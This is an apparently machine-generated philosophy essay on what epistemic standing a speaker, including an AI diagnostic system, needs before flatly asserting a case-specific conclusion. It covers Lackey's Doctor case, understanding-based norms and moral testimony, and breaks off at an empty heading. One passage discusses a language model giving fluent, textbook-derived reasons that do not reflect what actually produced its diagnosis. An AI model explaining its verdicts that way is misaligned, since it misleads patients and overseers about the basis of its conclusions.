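# What an AI system needs before it may assert a conclusion about a particular case: understanding, knowledge or reliable grounds

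## Assertion, its norms and the kinds of epistemic standing

A machine learning system, a program that has learned its task from examples, processes a patient's abdominal scan and states, "This patient has pancreatic cancer." Even if the statement is true, one can ask whether the system was in a position to make it. Philosophers have debated this question about human speakers since the 1990s, as the question of the norm of assertion, and still disagree. Some hold that a speaker must know the claim to be true. Others require only good enough grounds for it. A third group thinks that even knowledge can be insufficient, at least when an expert speaks as an expert, and that the speaker must also understand why the conclusion was the right one to draw. Almost all of this literature is about people, so applying it to the scan example below is an inference.

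The sentence about the patient is a case-specific conclusion, meaning a claim about one particular person, object or event. "Pancreatic cancer is usually found late" is a general claim. We check it by counting over many patients, so one patient whose tumour was found early does not refute it. Whether the sentence about this patient is true depends only on the facts of this patient's case.

A flat assertion, one made without a hedge, also differs from a stated probability. "There is a 94 per cent chance that this patient has pancreatic cancer" can be a fair report of the evidence even if the patient turns out to be healthy. "This patient has pancreatic cancer" is a flat assertion, and ordinary speakers treat the difference as real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a pattern that Peter Unger pointed out in 1975. When a speaker responds to a challenge by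 moving from a plain claim to "probably", most people hear a retreat to a weaker claim.

### Two systems that could produce the sentence

One candidate is a classifier. Its developers collect scans from patients whose later diagnosis is on record, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit those diagnoses well. Given a new scan, the classifier returns a score, say 0.94, and someone must choose the cut-off above which the surrounding software states the diagnosis without qualification. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) describes a similar system, REDMOD, a research model that measures fine tissue texture in routine abdominal CT scans and found 73% of cancers before any tumour was visible. According to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early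 pancreatic cancer*, the test used scans from 219 patients who had looked healthy to radiologists but later developed the disease, and from 1,243 matched patients who did not. REDMOD is not yet approved for clinical use in the United States. The other candidate is a language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece, then trained further to answer questions in prose. Many such models also accept images. A language model can write the diagnosis and then give reasons for it, such as a mass in the head of the pancreas and a widened duct. Because the same process produces both, the stated reasons may or may not be what led to the diagnosis.

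### What an assertion is, and what a norm of assertion is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as the act of claiming that something is the case. The same content can be expressed without being asserted. A speaker who says "If this patient has pancreatic cancer, the surgeon should see the scan today" does not assert the diagnosis, because the whole sentence can be true of a healthy patient. Someone can also ask whether the patient has cancer, suppose it for the sake of argument, or recite it on stage. Guesses and conjectures are harder to distinguish from assertions because they too put something forward as true in a weak sense, and the entry notes that the stronger sense is hard to spell out without using the word "assertion" again. Here, an assertion is a speech act that puts a claim forward as true, as opposed to guessing, supposing or reciting it. Some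 philosophers doubt that a machine can perform such an act, but the rest of this section is written as if it could.

A norm of assertion is a rule about what epistemic standing a speaker needs for an assertion to be proper. Epistemic standing is how well the speaker's evidence, knowledge or understanding supports a claim. Timothy Williamson started the current debate in 1996 with the schema "One must: assert p only if p has C," where p is any claim. The debate is about what C should be. The three best-known answers follow.

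- The truth norm: one is well placed to assert something only if it is true.
- The justification norm: one is well placed to assert something only if one has good reasons or justification for it.
- The knowledge norm: one is well placed to assert something only if one knows it.

An assertion that breaks the norm, such as a lie or a careless diagnosis, is still an assertion. Williamson takes the norm to be more than a rule of good conduct. He thinks it makes assertion the act it is, much as the rules of chess make chess the game it is. Many philosophers who debate what the norm requires don't rely on this further thesis.

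One need not accept that a single rule covers every assertion. Keith DeRose, who favors the knowledge norm, called Williamson's belief in a single rule "little more than an item of faith", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* reports. Several philosophers now hold that the standard varies with the setting. If they are right, a system that gives a diagnosis could have to meet a different standard from one that names the capital of Peru, even if both use a plain declarative sentence.

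### Standing, blame and what is best to say

Examples in this literature easily mix three separate questions: whether the speaker is epistemically well placed, whether the speaker deserves blame, and whether speaking was the right thing to do, everything considered.

In a stock example, you walk into a café and see that the clock reads 4.35. It is 4.35, but the clock has been stopped at that time for days. Someone asks you the time, and you answer "4.35". Your answer is true and you had a good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say that you did not know the time, because you were right by luck. Under the knowledge norm, your answer is therefore improper, which sounds harsh. DeRose replies by distinguishing two kinds of propriety. An assertion has primary propriety if it meets the norm, and secondary propriety if the speaker had reason to think that it did. Your answer has only secondary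 propriety, which is why nobody would reproach you for it.

Similarly, suppose someone mistakenly files another patient's scan under this patient's name, the system reads it correctly, and both patients happen to have pancreatic cancer. The system's statement is true, and the process behind it is normally trustworthy, but the assertion is still improper under the knowledge norm. Any blame belongs to whoever misfiled the scan.

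Critics of DeRose's manoeuvre argue that if an assertion is acceptable whenever the speaker reasonably believes it meets the rule, the rule should require only that reasonable belief, which would make it a justification norm. The evidence for these norms is also hard to interpret. Philosophers test them against their sense of what sounds right in a given case, and that reaction may concern either the speaker's epistemic standing or the speaker's blamelessness. Two theorists can therefore share the reaction to the stopped clock and still disagree about which norm it supports.

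The all-things-considered question brings in every other consideration. A doctor may know the diagnosis and still be wrong to announce it in a crowded corridor, or to a patient who has asked to hear it next week with her husband present. Other considerations can also make it acceptable to assert something without meeting the norm. Kvanvig, in *Norms of Assertion*, notes that every party to the dispute allows a speaker to break the norm when someone's life is at stake. A hospital might sensibly have its software raise an alarm on thin evidence because a missed tumour does more harm than a second scan. That would be a reason to issue a warning, but it would not strengthen the evidence. Carter and Gordon (2011), in a different work also titled *Norms of Assertion*, exclude such cases by always writing that a speaker is or is not "properly epistemically positioned" to assert something, which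 restricts the question to the first of the three.

### "Only if" and "if"

The norms listed above all use "only if", so each states a necessary condition, without which an assertion is improper. A sufficient condition would be enough to make an assertion proper. Citizenship, for example, is necessary for voting in most national elections but not sufficient, since a six-year-old citizen may not vote.

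The knowledge norm comes in both forms, and Carter and Gordon set them apart:

- The necessity claim: one is properly epistemically positioned to assert something only if one knows it.
- The sufficiency claim: one is properly epistemically positioned to assert something if one knows it.

In the case of the scan, the necessity claim implies that if a system does not know the diagnosis, it should assert only something weaker, such as a probability. The sufficiency claim implies that once the system knows the diagnosis, it needs no better evidence or grasp of the case to assert it. A philosopher can accept either claim and reject the other. Those who require only reliable or reasonable grounds reject the necessity claim, while those who require understanding reject the sufficiency claim.

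Most of the early debate was about whether knowledge is necessary for assertion. Its sufficiency seemed less doubtful, since if a speaker who merely has good reasons may assert, surely one who knows may too. DeRose defended the view that knowledge is both necessary and sufficient in 2002, and John Hawthorne expressed sympathy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* lists later counterexamples to sufficiency from Jessica Brown, Jennifer Lackey, Adam Carter and Mikkel Gerken, and replies by Matthew Benton and Mona Simion. Lackey's best-known case is a doctor who passes on a colleague's diagnosis without having seen the test results.

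Carter and Gordon think such examples count against what they call the quantitative view, which assumes that whether a speaker may assert something depends only on how much support the speaker has for it. In their reading, the three standard norms share this assumption and differ only over how much support an assertion needs: none beyond the truth of the claim, some, or enough for knowledge. Knowledge requires the most support, so a speaker who has it satisfies all three norms. If that speaker can still be badly placed to make the assertion, they must lack something other than more support of the same sort.

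The argument needs two qualifications. First, an "only if" norm states only a necessary condition, so its defenders can accept every counterexample to sufficiency without giving up the norm. Second, not everyone treats knowledge as the highest epistemic standing. Jason Stanley has proposed a certainty norm, which requires a speaker to have the highest degree of justification. On that view, knowledge can be insufficient for assertion simply because the speaker has too little justification.

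### Knowledge, justification and testimony

The traditional analysis says that a person knows something when it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. The stopped clock shows why most philosophers now add a condition to rule out luck. Two features of knowledge matter for the scan. First, knowledge requires truth, so a system that calls a healthy patient ill did not know that the patient was ill, however good its record. Second, a person can know one fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) notes that a person can know that it is raining without knowing much else, such as why it is raining or when it will stop. The belief condition is also hard to apply to machines, because it is unclear whether a classifier or a language model believes anything.

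Justification is whatever makes a belief well supported, whether or not the belief is true. Philosophers disagree about what it requires. Some hold that the speaker must be able to produce the reasons; Gerken, for instance, says an asserter must be able to articulate them, to a degree that depends on the conversation. Others hold that the belief needs only reliable grounds, meaning support from a process that gives true results often enough under the conditions in which people use it. A human radiologist usually has both reasons and reliable grounds, but a classifier may have an excellent record and no reasons that it could put into words.

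Testimonial knowledge is knowledge gained by accepting what another person says. Most of what people know about medicine, history or their own date of birth comes this way. In a long-running debate, reductionists say that the hearer needs independent reasons to trust the speaker, while non-reductionists say that the speaker's word is enough if there are no warning signs. The two sides disagree about whether directions from a complete stranger give knowledge. As Carter and Gordon point out, both accept that truthful testimony from a knowledgeable expert gives knowledge when the hearer has correctly identified the speaker as an expert and has no reason for doubt.

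Testimony enters the scan example in two places. The patient who hears the diagnosis would be learning it from the system, if anyone can learn by testimony from a machine. Less obviously, the system may itself be relaying testimony. A language model with access to the patient's file might find a radiologist's note of "pancreatic cancer" and repeat it without using the scan. Any knowledge it then had of the diagnosis would be second-hand.

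### Three kinds of understanding

Philosophers classify understanding by the grammar of the sentences that ascribe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* traces this division largely to Kvanvig.

Propositional understanding is understanding that something is so, as in "The nurse understands that the patient has pancreatic cancer." It is doubtful that this is a distinct state. Baumberger identifies it with propositional knowledge, or knowing that something is so. Gordon (2012), in *Is There Propositional Understanding?*, argues that every apparent instance is some other state. Sometimes the phrase is only a hedge, as in "I understand that your appointment is at three", where the speaker leaves room for correction.

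Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject matter, including how its parts are related. An oncologist who understands pancreatic cancer can relate how it arises to how it spreads, and both to which treatments work and which fail. Objectual understanding comes in degrees and seems compatible with some mistakes, since nobody would deny that an oncologist understands the disease just because she has one false belief about a rare subtype. How many errors it allows, and how central they can be, is disputed.

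Understanding-why is grasp of why a particular thing is so, or of why it was judged to be so. A doctor can understand the evidence for a diagnosis without understanding what caused the disease. For example, a radiologist may conclude that a patient has pancreatic cancer because there is a mass and the duct behind it is blocked, but often no doctor could explain why the patient developed the cancer.

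Understanding why something happened also requires grasping the real reason. Someone who thinks an arsonist burnt down a house, when the cause was faulty wiring, does not understand why it burnt down, even if their explanation is coherent. The same should hold for judgments. If a language model attributes its diagnosis to a mass in the pancreas, but a phrase in the referral letter actually determined the output, a reader who believes the explanation does not understand why the system reached its conclusion.

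Most writing about understanding and AI concerns the person who reads the system's output. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019), for example, separates a person's understanding of why an opaque model made a decision from their understanding of the model as a whole. The norm of assertion applies instead to the speaker, which here is the AI system. An engineer who worked out exactly which patch of a scan drove a classifier's score would understand why the classifier gave that output, but it would not follow that the classifier understood this too.

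## The view that the speaker must understand why the conclusion was reached

Arguments that knowledge is not always enough for assertion usually start with Jennifer Lackey's example of a doctor who passes on a colleague's diagnosis without having seen the test results. In 2011, Lackey published the version that most people discuss.

### The Doctor case

Matilda has been an oncologist at a teaching hospital for fifteen years. She orders an ultrasound and an MRI for Derek, who has had severe abdominal pain for a couple of weeks. The results arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a capable medical student training in oncology, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy correctly tells Matilda that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, but has no time to describe the results or explain how she reached her conclusion. Matilda then tells Derek that she is very sorry, but he has pancreatic cancer.

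Lackey thinks that Matilda knows the diagnosis. It is true, Matilda believes it, and she has good reason to trust Nancy, who is reliable. Lackey also thinks that Matilda is not in an epistemic position to state it flatly to Derek. If both judgments are right, the sufficiency claim is false, because a person can know something and still lack the standing to assert it.

Lackey calls what Matilda has "isolated second-hand knowledge". It is second-hand because it rests wholly on Nancy's word, and isolated because Matilda knows little or nothing else that bears on whether Derek has this disease. Her fifteen years of experience don't change that, because they gave her knowledge of pancreatic cancer in general but almost none about Derek.

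Such knowledge is often good enough to pass on. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, recounts a variant in which Matilda mentions the diagnosis to her husband over dinner. Lackey thinks that Matilda may assert it there, confidentiality aside. The problem arises when the hearer has a right to expect more, as Derek does from his oncologist. He might expect her to have looked at the results, to have reasons for preferring this diagnosis to another, or to know how large the tumour is. Lackey thinks these expectations reflect a general duty that an expert speaking as an expert should be able to explain or justify the verdict, at least in part. If Derek asked what the MRI showed, Matilda could only answer that somebody had told her the diagnosis, and Lackey thinks he would be entitled to feel "epistemically cheated".

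Her Recommendation case has the same structure with less at stake. Josie, a philosophy professor, is writing a reference for Mitchell, who is applying to doctoral programmes. She writes that he has very polished writing skills. This is true, and she knows it, but only because a trustworthy colleague told her. Mitchell has been in her class for a few weeks, and she has not yet read any of his work.

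Carter and Gordon generalize the two stories into a method for constructing counterexamples. A speaker learns something from a person she has correctly identified as an expert, and she has no reason to doubt it, so she knows it. But the expert is her only source, and she knows almost nothing else about the matter. Carter and Gordon think any such speaker is badly placed to assert what she knows. Their method is too broad as it stands, because it also covers Matilda at the dinner table. It needs Lackey's further condition that the hearer may reasonably expect more.

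Anderson rejects the premise that the doctor knows the patient has cancer. He argues that if she can't say whether the cancer is terminal or whether the patient needs surgery, she has only a true belief and is passing it off as knowledge. This is hard to accept. Carter and Gordon observe that if even a recognised expert's word, the best kind of testimony, doesn't give knowledge, people know far less than they suppose. Derek can't answer those questions either when he leaves the consulting room, and it would be strange to say that he still doesn't know he has cancer.

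### Which kind of understanding Matilda lacks

Lackey says that Matilda needs a different kind of support for the diagnosis, but does not explore what kind. Carter and Gordon conclude, by elimination, that Matilda needs understanding. In a footnote to a later paper, *Knowledge, Assertion and Intellectual Humility* (2016), they report that Lackey does not regard understanding as what is missing from her cases.

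According to Carter and Gordon, saying that someone "understands that" something is so either means that they know it or merely hedges the claim. On this account, we can't say that Matilda knew that Derek had cancer but didn't understand that he had it. She had the knowledge, and a hedge only softens a claim, so it isn't something she could lack.

Matilda does not need objectual understanding, the grasp of a whole subject matter (here, cancer), although it looks more promising because it is the most comprehensive kind. Suppose she knew everything about Derek's results and was skilled at diagnosis, but had a patchy grasp of how cancers arise and how often doctors can cure them. Nobody would criticise her for telling Derek what his results showed. Carter and Gordon go further and imagine someone who can interpret such results accurately but lacks an oncologist's understanding of the disease.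 Derek might not ask this person about treatment, but he could hardly object to hearing the diagnosis from them.

Objectual understanding, or understanding of a subject matter, would not be enough either. If Matilda were one of the world's foremost authorities on cancer but still had only Nancy's one-line report, her assertion would seem no better. The subject matter could be narrowed from cancer to Derek's cancer, but Carter and Gordon reply that understanding so small a subject just is understanding why something about it is the case.

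The remaining option is understanding-why. On one reading, Matilda must understand why Derek has pancreatic cancer, so she would need to know the causes, perhaps a parent who died of the disease, a bacterial infection and a long history of obesity. This requirement is too strong, because someone who has studied Derek's results thoroughly may know none of these causes and still be well placed to tell him the diagnosis. Knowing the causes also isn't enough, since a friend of Derek's sister might know the whole family history, and so understand why he fell ill, without being entitled to announce his diagnosis.

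Carter and Gordon conclude that Matilda does not understand why Derek's condition was diagnosed as it was. If she did, she could complete the sentence "Derek was given a pancreatic cancer diagnosis because" with something informative. This understanding centres on a true belief that Derek's results indicate pancreatic cancer and exclude the alternatives. The belief must also come from the right sort of familiarity with the case, such as seeing the results or hearing exactly what the ultrasound and MRI showed.

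The second of those routes makes the requirement easier to meet than it first sounds, because Matilda doesn't have to look at the images herself. With five more minutes, Nancy could have described to her a mass in the head of the pancreas and a blocked duct behind it. Matilda's knowledge would still have been second-hand but no longer isolated, so she could have told Derek.

How much familiarity a speaker needs depends on the speaker's role, and Carter and Gordon offer no general formula. A judge who declares a defendant innocent should have heard the witnesses or seen the documents. A mathematics teacher who marks an answer wrong should know which rule the pupil misapplied. She falls short if she can only cite the answer key, but she doesn't need to be able to explain why the axioms of arithmetic are true.

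Understanding why a conclusion was reached does not always put a speaker in a position to assert it. Suppose Nancy had been too tired to read the results, had guessed, and had told Matilda so. Matilda would then understand exactly why Derek received his diagnosis, but she could not properly repeat it. Carter and Gordon can exclude this case because they also require the belief that the results point to cancer. So they require two things: the speaker must understand what led to the diagnosis, and what led to it must support it. A competent doctor usually meets both requirements, but it is possible to meet one without the other, and with machines this may happen often.

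### How far the requirement extends

Carter and Gordon argue that understanding is required only for a restricted class of assertions, which they decline to define exactly. The clearest cases are statements by people whose role leads others to expect some expertise from them. By contrast, someone who sees a yellow bird can say that it is yellow without understanding why.

Within that group they distinguish weak experts from strong ones. Their weak expert is a university lecturer with a recent doctorate in physics who makes a controversial claim about quantum mechanics. The lecturer must understand why the claim has been judged true. They think we expect more from a strong expert, a world leader such as Stephen Hawking, who should be able to place the claim within a much wider body of explanation. That takes objectual understanding of the field. The standard rises with the speaker's reputation,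 so the same sentence could be proper from the lecturer and improper from Hawking, even if both had identical evidence for it.

This is why Carter and Gordon reject the quantitative view, on which only the amount of support matters. Its defenders could make the weaker claim that knowledge always provides *enough* support for an assertion, although sometimes not the right kind. Carter and Gordon reply that these defenders would be giving up the sufficiency claim, because a speaker could then know something without being in a position to assert it. They doubt even the weaker claim, since a high-stakes decision might call for more support than knowledge requires.

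Carter and Gordon also reject the assumption that a rule which governs some assertions must govern all of them. They point out that Williamson gave no argument for it beyond saying that a simple account would be "theoretically satisfying, if it worked". Simplicity is a reason to prefer one account over another when both fit the cases, but Carter and Gordon think the simple one doesn't fit them. One could drop the assumption and still keep the knowledge norm, by holding that every assertion requires knowledge and that some also require understanding.

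### Whether Matilda's fault is epistemic

Peter Milne agrees that something is wrong with Matilda's conduct but denies that the fault is epistemic. He argues that social roles can oblige people to have certain evidence at hand. In his view, people criticise an oncologist who cannot produce this evidence because she has failed in her role, but she is still entitled to assert what she knows.

Lackey replies that Milne has the explanation backwards, and that hospitals disapprove of such assertions because the assertions are epistemically defective. Carter and Gordon adopt this reply. Lackey argues that if the medical profession changed its rules to let specialists base a diagnosis on a single report from someone else, patients would stop treating a specialist's verdict as authoritative and would have less reason to consult specialists.

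The answer shows that the rule has an epistemic purpose, but not quite that the rule is about assertion. A hospital might require its surgeons to read new research every month for purely epistemic reasons, and a surgeon who skipped a month would break a rule of her job without becoming less entitled to state what she knows. *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* (Bird and Hills 2024) takes a position close to Milne's. Where people do feel that an expert has let them down, the paper attributes the feeling to expectations built into the particular relationship. The dinner-table variant fits that diagnosis, since Matilda is equally expert and equally ignorant of the details when she talks to her husband. It also fits Lackey's account, on which what the hearer may expect sets the standard. The remaining disagreement is about whether an expectation that arises from a relationship can be part of an epistemic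 norm, and the Doctor case can't settle it.

A different objection appeals to what Matilda implies. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that speakers often convey more than their words mean, because hearers assume that speakers are being cooperative. A patient whose oncologist announces a diagnosis will assume that the oncologist has examined the results. Matilda never says that she has, but she lets Derek think so. Perhaps her only fault is that she misleads him.

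Carter and Gordon accept that she misleads him, and argue that she does so about her own epistemic standing, which she could not have done if that standing had been adequate. They contrast this with telling the singer Lyle Lovett to his face that plenty of singers have purer voices. The speaker would have ample grounds for that claim, and making it would be wrong only because it is rude.

Lackey thinks that misleading Derek isn't Matilda's only fault, because he would be right to resent a flat diagnosis even if she admitted that she had seen none of the test results and had no specific reasons to offer. Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge* (2016), finds this implausible. In his version, Matilda explains that she hasn't had time to review the results properly, that the diagnosis is unfortunately not in doubt, and that they should meet again soon to go through everything. Derek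 may be disappointed, but Benton thinks any resentment he still feels has moral or professional grounds. Compassion, for example, is a reason to deliver such news only when somebody can answer the patient's questions.

Benton's other argument is harder to answer. He makes Nancy a fully qualified colleague, as Lackey did in later work, and has her in the room to take Derek's questions. Matilda says the same sentence on the same basis, and the assertion now seems fine, even though she understands the diagnosis no better than before. Saying that she now speaks for both doctors doesn't explain the difference, because, as Benton points out, she could equally have spoken for both while Nancy was elsewhere.

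This is a problem for Carter and Gordon in particular, because they locate the missing understanding in the speaker. Benton considers a repair, under which an expert may assert something if she knows it and has good reason to believe that someone can explain it to the hearer then and there. He thinks even this rule is too strict, because his frank Matilda breaks it and her assertion is still acceptable. He also notes that, under this rule, nothing is wrong with Matilda's own relation to the diagnosis, although Lackey set out to show that something was. The rule still protects most of what Derek cared about, which was being able to find out why the doctors think he has cancer.

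### Moral and aesthetic verdicts

An understanding norm is hard to defend in medicine, because doctors depend on each other's results every day. Alexander Bird and Alison Hills base their counterexamples on that dependence and conclude that medical and scientific experts may assert what they know. They leave open whether the same is true in ethics and aesthetics, where they are less sure that dividing up the intellectual work is appropriate. They disagree on this point, with Bird accepting that knowledge is enough for assertion and Hills denying that it is enough in every field.

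Nothing seems wrong with asking a friend for the shortest route to a lake, or the best place to buy a suit, and simply believing the answer. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* contrasts this with deferring to a friend on a moral question, which many people find odd. Robert Hopkins, whom the paper quotes, explains the oddness by saying that testimony can supply moral knowledge but that moral knowledge gained this way isn't good enough.

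Hills gave the best-known defence of this thought in 2009. In one of the standard examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral questions. Rather than think them through, she takes a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. If it is wrong and the friend knows it, then on Hills's account Eleanor may now know it too, but she does not understand why it is wrong. To understand why, she would have to be able to draw conclusions about similar cases and work out when the verdict would change because the reasons for it no longer applied. Eleanor can't tell whether her friend's verdict extends to oysters or lab-grown meat.

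Hills gives two reasons why this matters. First, she argues that a right action done from moral knowledge alone lacks moral worth, the kind of merit that reflects well on the person who acts. Second, she holds that understanding is part of good character. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* sets out her idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that a virtuous person is herself an authority on what is right, whereas someone who relies on another's word merely has access to one. In their joint paper, Bird and Hills conclude that if moral expertise consists in moral understanding, a person who makes a moral claim should do so from an understanding of why it is true.

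That last step is less secure than the earlier ones. Hills's reasons concern what people should want for their own moral beliefs, and they are stronger reasons against settling for testimony than against accepting it. Eleanor could stop eating meat tonight because her friend says it is wrong, then work out the reasons over the following month. She would lose no understanding by starting from her friend's word. A rule for speakers needs a further premise about what moral assertions are for, perhaps that they should help hearers see the reasons for themselves.

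The main reply to Hills is Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), which argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than testimony about anything else. People ask each other for moral advice, often wisely. Someone who suspects that anger is clouding her judgment may do well to take a calmer friend's word that she owes an apology. If Sliwa is right, the unease about Eleanor must have another source, such as her not bothering to think about the question when she had every opportunity to. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) criticizes Hills's account of understanding itself. For Hills, a person with moral understanding can explain why an act is right or wrong, follow someone else's explanation and reach moral verdicts of her own. Sliwa thinks this is too narrow, partly because it can't account for what people learn from living through something,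 and proposes that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. On her account, a speaker could have moral understanding but explain it badly.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, lists rival explanations of the unease. There may be no moral knowledge, or testimony may be unable to pass it on. Either explanation would undermine the argument against the sufficiency claim, because Eleanor would lack knowledge as well as understanding.

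The same suspicion has a longer history in aesthetics. According to *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), philosophers have argued since Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) that people should not base judgments of beauty on what others tell them. Someone who has only heard good reports of the film *Jaws* and calls it superbly suspenseful does sound like a fraud unless they add "apparently". But testimony may convey understanding more easily than this tradition allows. Hazlett argues that a reader can come to understand why *Jaws* is suspenseful from the critic Roger Ebert's explanation that Spielberg keeps the shark off screen for most of the film, like a bomb under a table that has not yet gone off. Josie's letter gives no such reasons for its verdict, which is also partly aesthetic, so a person could share Lackey's reaction to the Recommendation case and still think Matilda did nothing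 wrong.

People also ask language models moral questions. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Participants received ChatGPT's advice for or against the sacrifice, with or without an argument, and were told that it came from either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The advice shifted their judgments, and the presence of an argument did not explain its influence. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett argue that a person who is convinced by the reasons for advice may grow morally, while one who merely defers may stop growing or even lose understanding. In the first of their three studies, on everyday dilemmas, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found the models equally persuasive. According to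 the title of a paper by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), a language model rivals an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise.

These findings are about hearers, and a system can persuade people without being in a position to assert its conclusion. They do suggest that hearers will not enforce an understanding norm by themselves, because a speaker who lacks reasons loses no influence if a conclusion given without reasons persuades people as much as one given with them.

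Philosophers dispute whether a system needs moral understanding before people let it give such verdicts. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) argues that developers need not establish that a system has moral understanding, because what matters is whether people can trust it to speak and act acceptably. The paper doubts that these systems have genuine moral understanding. It concedes a tension over how far moral justification can be separated from moral understanding, and Hills would challenge that separation. Its standard also concerns conduct more than assertion. A system can behave well by declining to help a poisoner without stating that poisoning is wrong, let alone why. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler's more hopeful argument that AI systems may possess moral concepts and moral understanding and may respond to moral reasons. If he is right, Hills's norm would not rule out moral assertions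 by machines, and the question would become which systems have the abilities she describes.

### Political assertions

Gordon (2023) has since extended the understanding norm to politics in *Understanding of the norm of political discourse*. She starts from the liberal principle that political institutions are legitimate only if citizens can endorse them for reasons of their own. A voter who copies a reliable friend may know which policy is best, but has no such reasons. Gordon infers that political assertions have the function of producing understanding in hearers, which is the kind of premise about the purpose of assertion that Hills's case needs.

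Gordon's test case is Sam, a presidential press secretary who understands nothing about cybersecurity but has memorised a three-page briefing on an imminent cyberattack. The reporters come to understand the threat clearly and happen to ask no follow-up questions. Gordon thinks Sam's assertions are defective even though they fulfilled their function, because they did so by luck, like a heart that moves at random and happens to pump blood. She holds that anything with a function ought to fulfil it in the normal, reliable way. Speakers normally produce understanding in others by having it themselves, since only then can they deal with questions.

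The argument depends on its liberal starting point, and on the reporters having stayed silent only by luck. A press secretary with an expert beside her could answer questions reliably without understanding the subject, much as Matilda can with Nancy in the room. Gordon answers the worry that most political speech would break her norm by saying that understanding comes in degrees. A candidate can understand well enough why a tax will help the environment without being able to trace every dollar.

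### Matilda, Nancy and the machines

Lackey, Carter and Gordon write about human speakers, so applying their view to AI systems is an inference. The Doctor case makes this inference easy to draw, because a hospital could easily split the work between two programs in the same way. Suppose a hospital connects a language model to a scan classifier. The classifier processes Derek's scan and returns the label "pancreatic cancer" with a score of 0.94. The language model receives only the label and the score, and writes to Derek, "You have pancreatic cancer."

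Like Matilda, the language model relies entirely on a verdict from another source. It has no other information about Derek's pancreas. It may be able to write accurately and at length about how pancreatic cancer spreads and which drugs slow it. But Carter and Gordon's argument about the world's foremost authority applies here too. Even if that text reflected real understanding of the disease, it would not help explain why Derek received this diagnosis. If he asks, the model can truthfully answer only that the classifier gave a high score, which is like the teacher appealing to the answer key. A language model can also do something worse, which is to give a fluent account of a mass and a widened duct that comes from textbooks and not from Derek's scan. Derek would then have a false belief about why he was diagnosed.

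The classifier is like Nancy in that it processed the scan itself, as she read the results, so its verdict is not second-hand. But Nancy had reasons and lacked only the time to give them, so five minutes with her would have supplied what Matilda lacked. A classifier may have nothing to offer except its score, however long anyone waits. In the Doctor case, somebody in the hospital understands the diagnosis and Derek could ask to see her, but in the software version there may be no such person.

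One solution, suggested by Benton's variant, is to put a radiologist in the room. This works well when the tumour is visible, because the radiologist can find the mass on the scan and explain it to Derek. It works much less well for a system like REDMOD, which flags scans on which radiologists have seen no tumour, so the radiologist may find nothing on the scan to show him.

Engineers can sometimes work out what drove a classifier's score, and in doing so meet one of the two demands in Carter and Gordon's requirement without meeting the other. Suppose they discover that the score for Derek's scan depended on a faint mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, and that this hospital treats many cancer patients. They would then understand why the classifier gave its verdict, but this explanation would also show that the verdict had no proper support and that nobody should repeat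 it.

Carter and Gordon make a concession that seems to allow a classifier to assert a diagnosis. They say Derek would probably not object to hearing his diagnosis from a person whose only competence in cancer was interpreting tests for pancreatic cancer correctly. A classifier has this kind of narrow ability, but whether it meets their requirement depends on what interpreting a test involves. If it only means reliably returning the right answer, the classifier qualifies, but so would a person who sorted scans correctly with no idea what she was responding to. Carter and Gordon's requirement would then amount to a demand for reliable grounds, and they would largely agree with their opponents.

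They can't mean that, because a few paragraphs later they require the speaker to know the details of the results and to be able to say what the diagnosis was based on. Their narrow specialist must be someone who can point to the mass and say why it is not a cyst, even if she knows nothing about chemotherapy. A classifier that returns only a score does not meet this standard. One that also marked the region it relied on and named the features that distinguish a tumour from a cyst would come closer, provided the score was really based on those features and the system could be said to grasp them.

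The concession still exposes a weakness in the view. Its evidence is that Derek would not feel cheated, and people don't feel cheated by a pregnancy test, which gives a verdict about a particular person without any reasons. Presumably this is because nobody expects reasons from the test. Carter and Gordon already let the required familiarity vary with the speaker's role, so they could accept a lower standard for a label on a laboratory printout than for the same words from a conversational program that takes a patient's history and answers questions like a doctor. If Lackey's answer to Milne is right, a hospital could not avoid the higher standard just by announcing that its program never gives reasons, because patients who wanted a specialist's judgment would still not get what they came for.

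On the understanding view, a language model that has only a classifier's label and score, without the reasons for them, can still write, "The software that checked your scan flagged it as possible pancreatic cancer, and a radiologist needs to examine it." That claim is about what the classifier did, and the model needs no more understanding to make it than a birdwatcher needs to report a yellow bird. Stating the diagnosis flatly and adding that one has not seen the scan would not meet Lackey's standard, because the speaker would still be making an assertion they cannot support.

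## The view that knowledge is enough

On this view, if Matilda knew that Derek had pancreatic cancer, she was well placed to tell him so, even if she could say little about his scans. The view combines two claims. Evidence from ordinary conversation supports the first, that speakers need knowledge before they assert something. The second, that they need nothing more, is called the sufficiency claim and rests on separate arguments, many of them made in reply to cases like Matilda's.

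### The evidence from conversation

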